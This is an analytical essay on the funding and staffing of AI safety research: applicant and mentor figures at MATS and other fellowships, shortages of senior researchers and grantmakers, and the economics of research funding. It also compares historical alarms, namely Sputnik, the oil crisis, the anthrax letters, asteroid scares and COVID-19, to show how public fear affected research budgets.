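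No newer count is as broad. Olson said in March 2026 that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people, but this is a rough estimate and covers only the companies.

Funding is growing much faster than staff by any of these figures. Philanthropic funding is on course to more than triple from 2025 to 2026. Even if the field grew by 40% in that year, funding per worker would more than double. Some of the extra money will pay for computing power, and some is promised for later years.

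### Are more people applying?

MATS has the longest public record. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Dividing the size of each cohort by its acceptance rate gives a rough number of applicants. The other figures come from MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2026* pages, its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), and Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' review of the 2023–24 winter cohort.

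| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | About 90 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2023–24 | Not published | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2025 | About 2,300 | About 100 | Not published |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 | 100 |

Applications rose about 25-fold in the first three years, while places roughly tripled. Applications then seem to have levelled off, but the 2025 figure is an estimate. MATS also now runs three cohorts a year instead of two, which gives applicants more rounds to choose from, so total interest over the year may still have grown.

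Other programmes grew at very different speeds. In September 2025, Kidd (2025) wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications to MATS were rising by 70% a year and asked whether AI safety was growing at that rate. Two days later, Kidd added that applications to BlueDot Impact were rising 4.7-fold a year. People can take BlueDot's courses alongside a job, so applying commits them to much less than a summer at MATS in Berkeley. Pivotal, another research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025 and accepts about 3% of applicants.

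It is hard to say what drew these people to the field. The big rise at MATS followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but in those years AI systems also improved, AGI timelines shortened, and MATS expanded from alignment research into policy and security. 80,000 Hours shifted its career advice towards AGI in 2025. No programme has published figures detailed enough to show whether applications jumped in a particular month.

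In 2023 MATS advertised more widely, including on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. While applications were still open, it had not seen a large influx from these sources, so advertising alone probably did not produce the growth. Between summer 2025 and summer 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their ratings of AI's importance, but applications to MATS hardly moved, which counts against a simple link between the two.

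It's too early to tell whether the public alarm of late 2026 will lead to more researchers. MATS had finished analysing its summer applications by May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The first cohort that could show an effect starts in January 2027.

Layoffs elsewhere have probably added to the number of applicants. In a set of 2026 interviews with career-changers and employers, five people said that public discussion of AI risk was reaching professionals outside the field just as governments, nonprofits and technology companies were laying off experienced staff. People who lost a job and read about AI around the same time may not know which led them to apply.

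There are also fewer applicants than applications. Most fellowships reject at least 95% of applicants, so a sensible person applies to several and tries again the next year. Chatbots have made each application easier to write, and recruiters complain of résumés that match the job description too closely to be genuine.

### Why MATS rejects most applicants

MATS used three stages to choose its summer 2026 fellows.

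1. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It rejected 212 of the 2,203.
2. Language models scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. This removed another 1,187.
3. The remaining 804 applied to particular mentors or research groups. The mentors gave 519 of them a test or an interview, and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

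So mentors saw promise in 50% more people than MATS could offer a place. Those 63 are the clearest case of lost talent. The other 2,014 may include many more talented people, because MATS's own research suggests that applications are a poor guide to ability. MATS (2026) compared five cohorts and found that applications explained at most about a quarter of the differences in how mentors later rated participants. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The comparison covers only people MATS accepted, who resemble each other more than applicants in general, so applications may be better for weeding out weak candidates than for ranking strong ones.

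There is little sign that MATS gets much better researchers by turning away 20 applicants for each one it accepts instead of two. Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Those ratings could hide some improvement, since mentors may have become harder to impress, and MATS staff have said that fellows' technical skills are improving.

### The shortage of senior researchers

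In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. Most said that plenty of talented juniors wanted to join, but there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money for more.

Organisations respond by hiring only people who need almost no supervision. Because they need to avoid bad hires, they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate, which count for more than degrees, interviews or even publications. This makes a fellowship valuable, since it gives an established researcher three months to watch a newcomer work, and it makes getting hired very hard for anyone who didn't get one. A few larger employers could have supervised more people but could not get permission to add posts.

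AI may be making the shortage worse. Several managers told MATS that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding agents because they can tell when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept whatever the agent writes. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions. If AI progress convinces a student to join the field, it may also remove the job the student hoped to start in.

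These are impressions from 23 conversations, only a few of them about policy work, and MATS benefits if the field is thought to need more training. MATS's own figures show that people willing to give a newcomer some hours are not scarce. The programme went from more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022 to 1.2 in summer 2026. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. The shortage is probably of people whom an organisation would trust to choose a research direction and run a team full-time.

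Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who each supervise three juniors, and a tenth of the juniors become senior every year. After a year there are 130 seniors, who can supervise 390 juniors, so the field has grown by 30%, from 400 people to 520, with only 120 recruits. Doubling the number of applicants would not increase this growth, and neither would doubling the budget, unless the money brought in seniors from elsewhere. But if juniors became senior twice as fast, the field would grow by 60%.

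### Experienced people who can't get in

The obvious remedy is to recruit experienced people. The interviewers who heard about layoffs in 2026 spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety and had 15 years' experience on average. They also spoke to 7 people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs. At least three of the professionals had left secure, well-paid work to try to enter the field.

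One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. If each application took four hours, the applicants together spent well over a year of full-time work on it. At another organisation, a manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months because some employers preferred to leave them unfilled rather than risk hiring the wrong person.

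One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others could not tell what employers wanted. Several organisations asked about events attended and programmes completed, which favours people who already belong to the AI safety and effective altruism community. Someone who has run a government department may have done neither, and the recruiter may not know how to judge the experience they do have. Seven of the professionals eventually could not keep trying.

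Most of these people came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about hiring problems, so those with bad experiences may be overrepresented. Employers also had some reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

Even support jobs are hard to get. Kidd says MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations jobs, and he thinks that finance, legal and personnel jobs often don't require deep knowledge of AI safety. If employers agreed, they could hire people from outside the field for these jobs and leave their own experts free to supervise research.

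### The shortage of grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who manages grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote the foundation's May 2026 appeal for more grantmakers. The foundation had already extended the application deadline to May 24 because too few people had applied. Muehlhauser wrote that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, the foundation often ended up with one fewer grantmaker instead of a slightly worse one.

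According to a rough estimate from March 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. If they handled all the $1.85 billion that funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026, each would be responsible for $31–62 million.

One reader, the blogger Scott Alexander, objected that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could use more money straight away. He has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people like him for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups of this kind. He argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

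Muehlhauser gave reasons a good organisation may have a funding gap. He also replied that the new staff would spend most of their time working out what the field lacks, sketching an organisation to provide it and finding someone to run it. This takes far more hours per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient had closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff for it.

Both of them have a point. Five extra grants of $10 million would come to about 5% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety this year, and two or three temporary staff could probably check them. Those staff wouldn't help with the other 95%, and they wouldn't create a new organisation. But a foundation that believes AGI may be three years away has a strong reason not to leave $50 million idle while it looks for something better.

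Alexander also objected to the appeal itself. A colleague of Muehlhauser's had once said that grantmakers needed perhaps six years' experience. If so, Alexander argued, thousands of capable people would read that the field was desperate, apply, and be told they weren't wanted. He had stopped urging friends to respond to such appeals. Muehlhauser answered that several of the team's grantmakers had come straight from university and granted large sums within 18 months. Another reader pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also admitted that the team could take on only so many junior staff before it needed more managers, a limit that research groups also face.

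Besides approving grants faster, Coefficient Giving has begun making larger ones. Most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. A $70 million grant takes less than 70 times as long to investigate as a $1 million one, so the same staff can give out more money. In September, the foundation still said staff time was the main limit on its work.

### What extra money buys

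More money can also raise salaries without adding researchers. Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that if scientists are the only cost of research, spending equals the number of scientists times their average pay. When spending doubles, the number of scientists can double, their average pay can double, or both can rise by less.

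The outcome depends on how readily people enter the field when pay goes up. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the number of workers when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, N is proportional to wᵉ and E is proportional to w¹⁺ᵉ, so doubling the budget multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1 + e)).

| Elasticity of supply | Extra researchers when spending doubles | Rise in pay |
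|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

Romer suspected that the American figure for scientists was low, partly because students knew so little about what they would earn. An assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science, mathematics and engineering for information. None sent figures on the range of graduates' salaries, but 7 of 10 business schools included salary information in their first reply.

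*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) looked for the effect in American pay data. Most research spending goes to salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so a sudden rise in government spending should raise pay. Goolsbee found that it did, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. This makes it less likely that a general boom in engineering caused the increase.

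Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of government research funding may be 30–50% too high. Higher pay for researchers also raised costs for companies that received no government money, so they could afford less research.

Later evidence is more encouraging. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) describes a study of OECD countries over 23 years by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen. Governments may fund industries that would have grown anyway, so the economists used changes in defence research budgets to isolate the effect of the money. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* reports that when government research funding for an industry or firm rose by 10%, private research spending rose by 4.3%. Research employment also rose, so the money did more than raise pay.

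*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) also found that increases in American non-defence research budgets led to more innovation and higher productivity. But these gains came in the long run, so similar gains might come too late for a funder who expects AGI by 2030.

Goolsbee's result applies to a whole country, which can't quickly produce more physicists. AI safety employs perhaps 1,100 people, and it can grow by drawing people from other work, such as the much larger software industry. The supply of juniors is clearly elastic, since MATS could fill its places many times over without offering more money. The supply of people who can lead a research team is probably much less elastic, and AI companies are competing to hire them too. More funding could therefore raise senior pay while hundreds of qualified juniors remain without jobs.

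Some of the new money is going into salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay more so they can compete for staff. Kidd collected the salaries that American nonprofits in AI safety and effective altruism must disclose, and the most common figure in 2023 was around $178,000. An organisation with 40 people on that salary would spend $1.8 million a year to give them all a 25% raise, enough to employ 10 more people at the old salary. The raise would still be worth it if it kept two or three senior researchers who could each train several juniors.

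### Paying scientists to change subject

Established scientists from other fields could solve the seniority problem immediately if changing subject were easy. The economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to get scientists to switch, using grant competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

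*Scientist-led or mission-oriented?* (Myers, 2019) describes two tests. The first compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of budget limits unrelated to their work. Winners published more than losers, and more of what they published was close to the chosen topic. Both effects faded after four or five years.

For the second test, Myers compared how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to a competition's topic, how much money was on offer, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists whose work is slightly unrelated to the topic don't apply even to generous competitions, changing direction must be very hard for them. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which was a common amount of change in the data. That is more than NIH awards through any of its usual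 grants. An earlier version of the research, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a fairly small change would require an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

At $4 million each, moving 100 established scientists part of the way towards AI safety would cost $400 million, or two-fifths of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Besides persuading scientists to move, the money would also pay for laboratories and assistants. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also found that unusually productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. If the effect fades after five years, that should matter little to a funder who expects AGI within five years.

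The price of drawing researchers into AI safety could be much lower. A machine-learning researcher can move from making models more accurate to making them harder to trick without learning a new science, while a biologist would need far longer to switch. Myers studied people who mostly wanted to continue their own research, and the American Economic Association notes that they responded much more to a topic's closeness to their work than to money. A scientist who thinks AGI is near and dangerous may move for a small grant or none. If public concern persuades even a few dozen such people, it could save funders more than small donors are ever likely to give.

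### Attempts to make more room

Myers knew of almost no research funder that pays scientists simply to change subject. AI safety has a few such funders. BlueDot Impact's career transition grants can support someone who leaves a job before finding another. Its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 much smaller grants, averaging about $650 and mostly for computing costs. These help a person produce work to show an employer but don't cover living expenses. Three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had won transition grants or paid fellowships. One who had made the switch called the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

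Fellowships are growing too. OpenAI has scheduled a pilot fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). One estimate has 2,000 to 2,500 people completing technical fellowships in 2026. If the field adds 40% to its 1,100 posts that year, there will be about five new graduates for each extra job. Some will already have jobs to return to, and others will work at companies that the count of posts leaves out. But without more posts, larger fellowships mostly shift the competition from fellowship places to jobs.

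It isn't clear how many fellows stay. MATS (2026) says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but its staff warn that the alumni survey is voluntary and attracts people who have done well. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which gathers data on more than 600 former fellows from several programmes, lists the share who remain after one, two or three years as an open question. The share is much lower for shorter courses. BlueDot Impact says on its *Technical AI Safety* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" now work to make AI go well, which is somewhere between 2% and 10%.

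Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, tries to create employers by finding people who could start ambitious safety organisations. Coefficient Giving thinks many of these people now work at leading AI companies. On its *Project Tailwind* page, it promises talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. MATS has also added a track for founders. A founder from an AI company adds a senior person to the field and creates perhaps a dozen jobs. If the founder leaves an existing safety nonprofit instead, that nonprofit loses a supervisor and will have to compete with the new organisation for other staff.

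Employers could also choose people faster. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let employers assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship, though candidates would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation for every fellow, so that fellows one group couldn't hire would have a trusted reference to show others. One career-changer suggested borrowing from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, in which a single national assessment qualified people for jobs at any federal agency. A similar assessment could spare applicants from proving themselves separately to every organisation, but organisations would still need room to hire them.

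## What earlier alarms did to research budgets

Public alarm about AI is too recent to show how long it can keep bringing money and people to safety research. Older scares have longer records, and the most useful are of American responses to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, the 1973 oil crisis, the anthrax letters of 2001, two asteroid scares and COVID-19.

Official series cover some of these budgets well. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives its budget in 2018 dollars, and *Space Activities of the U.S. Government* gives NASA's in 1998 dollars. The American Physical Society's *R&D Priorities Within the Department of Energy* uses 1995 dollars. The biodefence and asteroid figures are not adjusted for inflation. They come mainly from *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, which quotes Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious disease official, and from The Planetary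 Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

| Alarm | Budget | Before | Peak | Ten years after the alarm, or nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | NSF | $274 million (1957) | $2.87 billion (1968) | $2.76 billion (1967) |
| Sputnik, 1957 | NASA | $1.6 billion (1959, its first budget) | $23.5 billion (1965) | $21.4 billion (1967) |
| Oil crisis, 1973 | Federal energy research | About $1.5 billion (average for 1948–77) | $9.7 billion (1978) | $2.5 billion (1995) |
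| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Federal biodefence research | $50–75 million (2001) | $1.7 billion (2003 plan) | About $1.5 billion (2005) |
| Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | NASA asteroid detection | No regular programme | About $4 million | About $4 million (2004) |
| Chelyabinsk explosion, 2013 | NASA asteroid detection and defence | About $20 million | About $200 million (2024) | $138 million (2023) |

COVID-19 is missing because Congress paid for most of the response through emergency bills, and ten years have not yet passed.

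### Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. It carried little more than a radio transmitter, but a rocket that could launch it could also send a nuclear warhead to the United States.

American officials had plenty of warning before Sputnik. According to Richard J. Barber Associates' history of ARPA (now DARPA), a defence official told President Eisenhower in 1955 that the first country in orbit would gain great prestige. In November 1956 an intelligence estimate said the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite after November 1957, about a month later than it actually did. This short, accurate timeline did not change American plans. The government kept its satellite on a new rocket that would not be ready before 1958, although the army had one that could probably have launched a satellite in 1956.

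Historians disagree about how much Sputnik frightened the public. Barber Associates describe shock and fear as universal, and a government analysis described by NASA reported near-hysteria less than two weeks after the launch. But *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024) cites a survey in which 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik and 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. The book also cites the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who blames politicians and journalists for the panic, and it adds that scientists and defence companies saw a chance to win government money. The survey is better evidence about ordinary people, though some of them answered after the first American satellite was launched, when there was less to fear.

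Eisenhower thought the alarm excessive. He knew from secret U-2 spy flights that Soviet missiles were at most a few months ahead, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. He gave way in part, and the defence budget rose by about $2 billion, less than the $3–5 billion a year that the Gaither Committee, an official panel, had recommended. He appointed a science adviser, and the Pentagon set up ARPA in early 1958. That summer Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and school teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

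Many of these plans predated the alarm. Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible for education, recalled that the administration had turned to science teaching before Sputnik because its plan to build classrooms had little chance in Congress. The Senate had passed education funding in three successive Congresses, and the House had let it die each time, according to the Senate's history, quoted by STS Infrastructures. After the launch, a Senate clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and its sponsors put "National Defense" in the name. One sponsor, Carl Elliott, was holding education hearings when he heard about Sputnik, and an aide remembers him saying "This is our chance to do something," according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

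Scientists were equally well prepared. Barber Associates write that a group of government advisers had "a rather complete agenda" when Sputnik was launched. Eisenhower told his advisers that people were alarmed and thinking about science, and that this could be useful.

NSF's budget was rising quickly before Sputnik. It more than doubled in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. Spending on education almost quadrupled that year, from $26 million to $101 million, after reports about Soviet schools worried members of Congress. By 1959 it had quadrupled again, to $415 million. According to NSF's brief history of itself, Sputnik led the government to move faster on a course the agency had already recommended for university laboratories.

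Funding kept growing after the alarm faded. According to the National Science Foundation's *Reappraisal and Reorganization*, the urgency of late 1957 was far less apparent by 1958–59, the year NSF's budget jumped from $340 million to $899 million. Much of the later growth had other causes, though, including a surge in student numbers and President Johnson's wider programme of aid to education. The budget fell by 17% in 1969 and did not pass its 1968 level until 1985.

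NASA's budget rose faster and then fell much further. It nearly tripled from 1959 to 1961 and quintupled from 1961 to 1965 as the agency prepared to land people on the Moon. President Kennedy had set that goal in 1961, soon after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, so Sputnik explains the first rise better than the second. The budget had fallen by a third when astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, and by 1975 it was 59% below its peak.

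Sputnik also helped recruitment, because the government paid to train people from the start. NASA grew to more than 34,000 employees and 375,000 contractors, according to *Budget of NASA*. It could expand this quickly partly because it took over existing government laboratories. But the training money did not last as well as the research money. NSF's education spending peaked at $773 million in 1968 and fell to $50 million by 1983, half its pre-Sputnik level.

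### The oil crisis

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, which made the problem obvious to drivers.

The research budget before the crisis is harder to estimate. The Congressional Research Service puts federal spending from 1948 to 1977 at $51.6 billion for nuclear energy research and $17.1 billion for fossil fuel research, in 2016 dollars. Together that averages $2.3 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion in the 1995 dollars used for later years. The 1978 figure of $9.7 billion is more than six times that average, but the true rise was probably smaller because spending just before the crisis was likely above the long-run average.

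The crisis led the government to fund research on renewable energy and efficiency, which had received little before. Established programmes still got most of the money. White (2018), using Congressional Research Service figures, shows how the government divided its energy research funding from 1978 to 2018:

| Type of research | Share of funding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 36.6% |
| Fossil fuels | 23.9% |
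| Renewable energy | 17.5% |
| Energy efficiency | 15.6% |
| Electric systems | 6.4% |

This was partly reasonable, because coal and nuclear power can replace some imported oil. But nuclear and fossil fuel researchers also had existing laboratories and contracts, which made it easy to give them more money.

By 1995 the energy research budget had fallen by about three-quarters, and its share of the Energy Department's budget request had dropped from 45% in 1980 to 18%. Oil had become much cheaper in the 1980s, which made the research seem less urgent. There is little direct evidence about recruitment, but someone who began a doctorate in 1978 would have been in mid-career by 1995, with most of the field's funding gone.

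### The anthrax letters

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, soon after the attacks of September 11. Nobody can separate the effects of the two attacks on the budget, but together they brought the increase in biodefence spending that years of warnings had not. President Clinton had worried about biological attacks and asked for more money to prepare for them, but according to Police1, his own budget office or a sceptical Congress cut his requests.

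After the anthrax letters of 2001, Tom Ridge, President Bush's adviser on domestic security, made biodefence one of four areas that would receive huge funding increases. CIDRAP's *Bush proposes five-fold rise in NIH bioterrorism research for 2003* (2002) reports a request for $1.5 billion for the National Institutes of Health, up from $300 million. Anthony Fauci put the total at $1.7 billion and called the increase the largest single one for any discipline or disease in the agency's history. In 2005 the government was still spending roughly $1.5 billion a year on this research.

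Most of the money went to Fauci's institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Its budget grew from $2.34 billion in 2002 to $3.71 billion in 2003, according to NIAID's *Budget Overview and Historical Trends*. In 2003 the institute spent $373 million on construction and $54 million on training. Spending on training grew by only $8.5 million, less than 1% of the budget increase. Ordinary research grants also pay for students and young scientists, so total spending on new people was higher. Even so, the institute was paying for laboratories well before it could have trained many scientists to work in them.

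NIAID's staff also grew more slowly than its budget. In its 2003 request, the institute planned for 29% more staff and 94% more money than in 2001. Biodefence was new to much of the institute and proved difficult to fit into existing research. Fauci said the White House expected vaccines and treatments, and would not pay for research for its own sake.

### Asteroids

In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter. Congress took the danger to Earth seriously, at least by setting targets. In 1998 it told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and NASA began spending about $4 million a year on the search. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

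A 2005 law set NASA a deadline for finding hazardous asteroids, and the forecast of danger was widely accepted. Yet for the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, which was less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

The first large increase came in 2010, when the White House proposed spending five times as much on finding asteroids. The Obama administration had cancelled a plan to return to the Moon and wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. The proposal did not follow a recent impact or near miss.

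In February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than a thousand people. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says the explosion increased interest in the threat from asteroids, and NASA opened an office for planetary defence in 2016. But NASA's planetary defence budget had started rising three years before the explosion. When NASA asked to double it to $40 million for 2014, one of its reasons was a plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore.

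NASA's planetary defence budget reached $150 million in 2019, largely because of DART, a spacecraft that NASA would crash into an asteroid to change the asteroid's path. The Maryland laboratory that built DART had no other planetary missions to work on, and members of Congress from Maryland had probably helped it get money that NASA had not requested. A space telescope for finding asteroids kept losing NASA competitions to missions with more scientific appeal, and went ahead only after planetary defence got its own budget.

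Staffing lagged far behind the budget. In 2014, nine years after Congress set the harder target, one full-time employee oversaw NASA's asteroid search, according to NASA's Office of Inspector General. In 2025 the office still warned that a lack of staff could hold the programme back.

The programme also has a "tenuous hold" on its money, according to the Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*. The Space Review reported that in early 2025 the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth in 2032 rose above 1%, before better measurements ruled out the danger. A few months later the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% and its science programmes, including planetary defence, by 47%, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*.

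The same budget request would have ended a mission that NASA was considering sending to the asteroid Apophis. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA's Office of Inspector General, 2025) notes that Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. The mission was included in the proposed cuts even though few forecasts are as certain as this one.

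### Pandemics after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress spent enormous sums on fighting it. Preparing for the next pandemic proved much less popular.

In 2021 President Biden called for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, and Democrats in Congress considered cutting $25 billion of it, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Gabriel Bankman-Fried, whose brother Sam founded FTX, led a group that lobbied for the money. He said that having to fight for it "defies belief". In the next round of bargaining, according to an opinion article in The Hill, the administration would accept $15 billion as a first payment, a House committee had approved $16 billion, and senators were discussing at most $8 billion. Neither the original $30 billion nor any of the smaller sums became law.

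The administration tried again in October 2022, requesting $88 billion over five years, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022). Congress did not provide that either. A spending package in March 2024 included small increases for preparedness, totaling about $90 million, but took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money, according to Axios. The main preparedness law had partly lapsed in September 2023. Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024) reports that 19 Republicans had asked for the law's funding to return to its pre-COVID-19 level.

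Center Forward's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) gives an official estimate that the United States needed $79.5 billion for vaccines, treatments and similar defences from 2023 to 2027. Flat budgets would provide $33.1 billion of that, or about $6.6 billion a year, leaving a shortfall of $46.4 billion. The estimate may be too high because it came from the agencies that would spend the money.

A more basic objection is that a lack of money did not cause the poor response to COVID-19. Makary (2023), a surgeon who testified to the Senate, blamed bureaucracy and said that the National Institutes of Health, with $42 billion a year, had failed to do basic clinical research in time. If he was right, Congress had some reason to refuse more money. But his argument applies better to badly run agencies than to vaccines that companies will not develop without public money.

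Past scares helped produce preparedness laws. Inglesby (2023), a health security expert, told the House that threats to health had driven these laws since the first one in 2006, which followed the anthrax letters. However, the Global Health Technologies Coalition reports in *Twenty years of PAHPA* that funding to develop vaccines and drugs against emerging diseases has come mainly from emergency bills after crises such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. This is a poor way to build a workforce, because an employer cannot offer a scientist a permanent job with money that runs out in a year or two.

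### When belief was enough

In two of these cases, belief raised budgets without a dramatic event. Worry about Soviet schools helped to quadruple NSF's education spending before Sputnik, and the asteroid budget rose fivefold in 2010. Both increases were small in absolute terms, at roughly $75 million in today's dollars for NSF and $16 million for asteroids. The asteroid budget also rose because officials wanted somewhere to send astronauts.

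Larger requests failed when officials had only a forecast to support them. The warning that the Soviet Union might soon launch a satellite did not speed up the American satellite programme, and Clinton could not get the biodefence money he wanted. An official who believes in a danger can find a few million dollars in an existing budget, but needs a better argument to take billions from other programmes.

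A dramatic event often supplied that argument, but not always. The comet that hit Jupiter led to a very small programme, and COVID-19 led to almost no lasting increase in preparedness. This may be because neither had an enemy behind it. Sputnik, the oil embargo and the anthrax letters all seemed to be the work of hostile people or governments, and all three were followed by billions of dollars for research. Five cases are too few to establish this, and patterns are easy to find in hindsight. But if the pattern is real, a rogue AI agent may raise safety budgets less than an AI attack by a foreign government would.

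Existing plans, such as Elliott's education bill, also helped determine what the government funded when money became available. But having a plan did not guarantee funding, as the Biden administration discovered.

### How closely the cases resemble AGI

Asteroids are the closest match to AGI as a danger that experts forecast and few people have experienced. The comparison is discouraging because asteroid work should be easier to fund. Astronomers agree on how to calculate an orbit, Congress could set a precise target, and no company profits from making an impact more likely. AI safety researchers disagree about how large the danger is and what would count as solving the problem, and powerful companies may oppose their recommendations.

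But asteroid research depended on NASA and had no major private donor like Dustin Moskovitz, so delays at the agency could hold up the whole field. AI safety can grow through philanthropy while governments hesitate. Where it does need public money, the asteroid programme suggests linking the research to something officials already want, as Britain did when it presented alignment research as a way to increase trust in AI.

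Of the earlier alarms, Sputnik is the closest match to a race between rivals, and it shows how alarm can speed up such a race. After Sputnik, the defence budget rose by about $2 billion, while NSF's rose by $94 million, from $40 million to $134 million before adjusting for inflation. The Pentagon accelerated three missile programmes and kept two competing medium-range missiles when it had planned to choose one. The United States funded these weapons even though Eisenhower's intelligence suggested that the country was not seriously behind.

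The Gaither Committee is an especially close parallel. Eisenhower appointed it in April 1957 to study a $40 billion proposal for shelters to protect people if deterrence failed. The committee went beyond its instructions and recommended more weapons, including an increase in the first long-range missiles from 80 to 600. It did not rank the shelters among its top priorities. If the American public comes to believe that AGI is near and that China may build it first, politicians may likewise spend far more on beating China than on safety.

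Safety research could still gain from such a race. NSF received only a small fraction of the new money, but its budget more than tripled in a year. AI safety is also a small field, so it could grow quickly on a small share of a very large increase. Whether that growth would make people safer depends on how much the rest of the money speeds up AI.

The anthrax letters resemble an attack in which someone uses AI to kill people. The five deaths they caused, together with September 11, increased funding for biodefence research more than twentyfold, and much of the money went to the danger people feared. This is the most hopeful precedent for AI safety funding, but it also suggests that governments would favour work with quick practical uses, such as detecting attacks, over research on how to control systems that do not exist yet. New laboratories would also do little for AI safety if the field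 still lacked senior researchers to run them.

The oil crisis more closely resembles job losses from AI, which ordinary people would also notice in their household budgets. If AI caused such losses, research funding might rise for several years and fall once the economy recovered. Established organisations can also benefit from a new concern, as they did from the energy money. A government that wanted to respond quickly to AI might give most of its research money to universities and companies that already build AI, because they have the staff and computers to use it.

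COVID-19 suggests that a disaster may not lead to much spending on prevention. After an AI catastrophe, a government might spend hundreds of billions on repairing the damage and little on research to prevent the next one. Governments may also have less time to learn from a first AGI disaster than from a pandemic.

### The alarms that people forget

All these comparisons depend on which alarms people remember. Sputnik is famous partly because NASA followed it. If Congress had done nothing, fewer historians would have written about the satellite's effect on American science.

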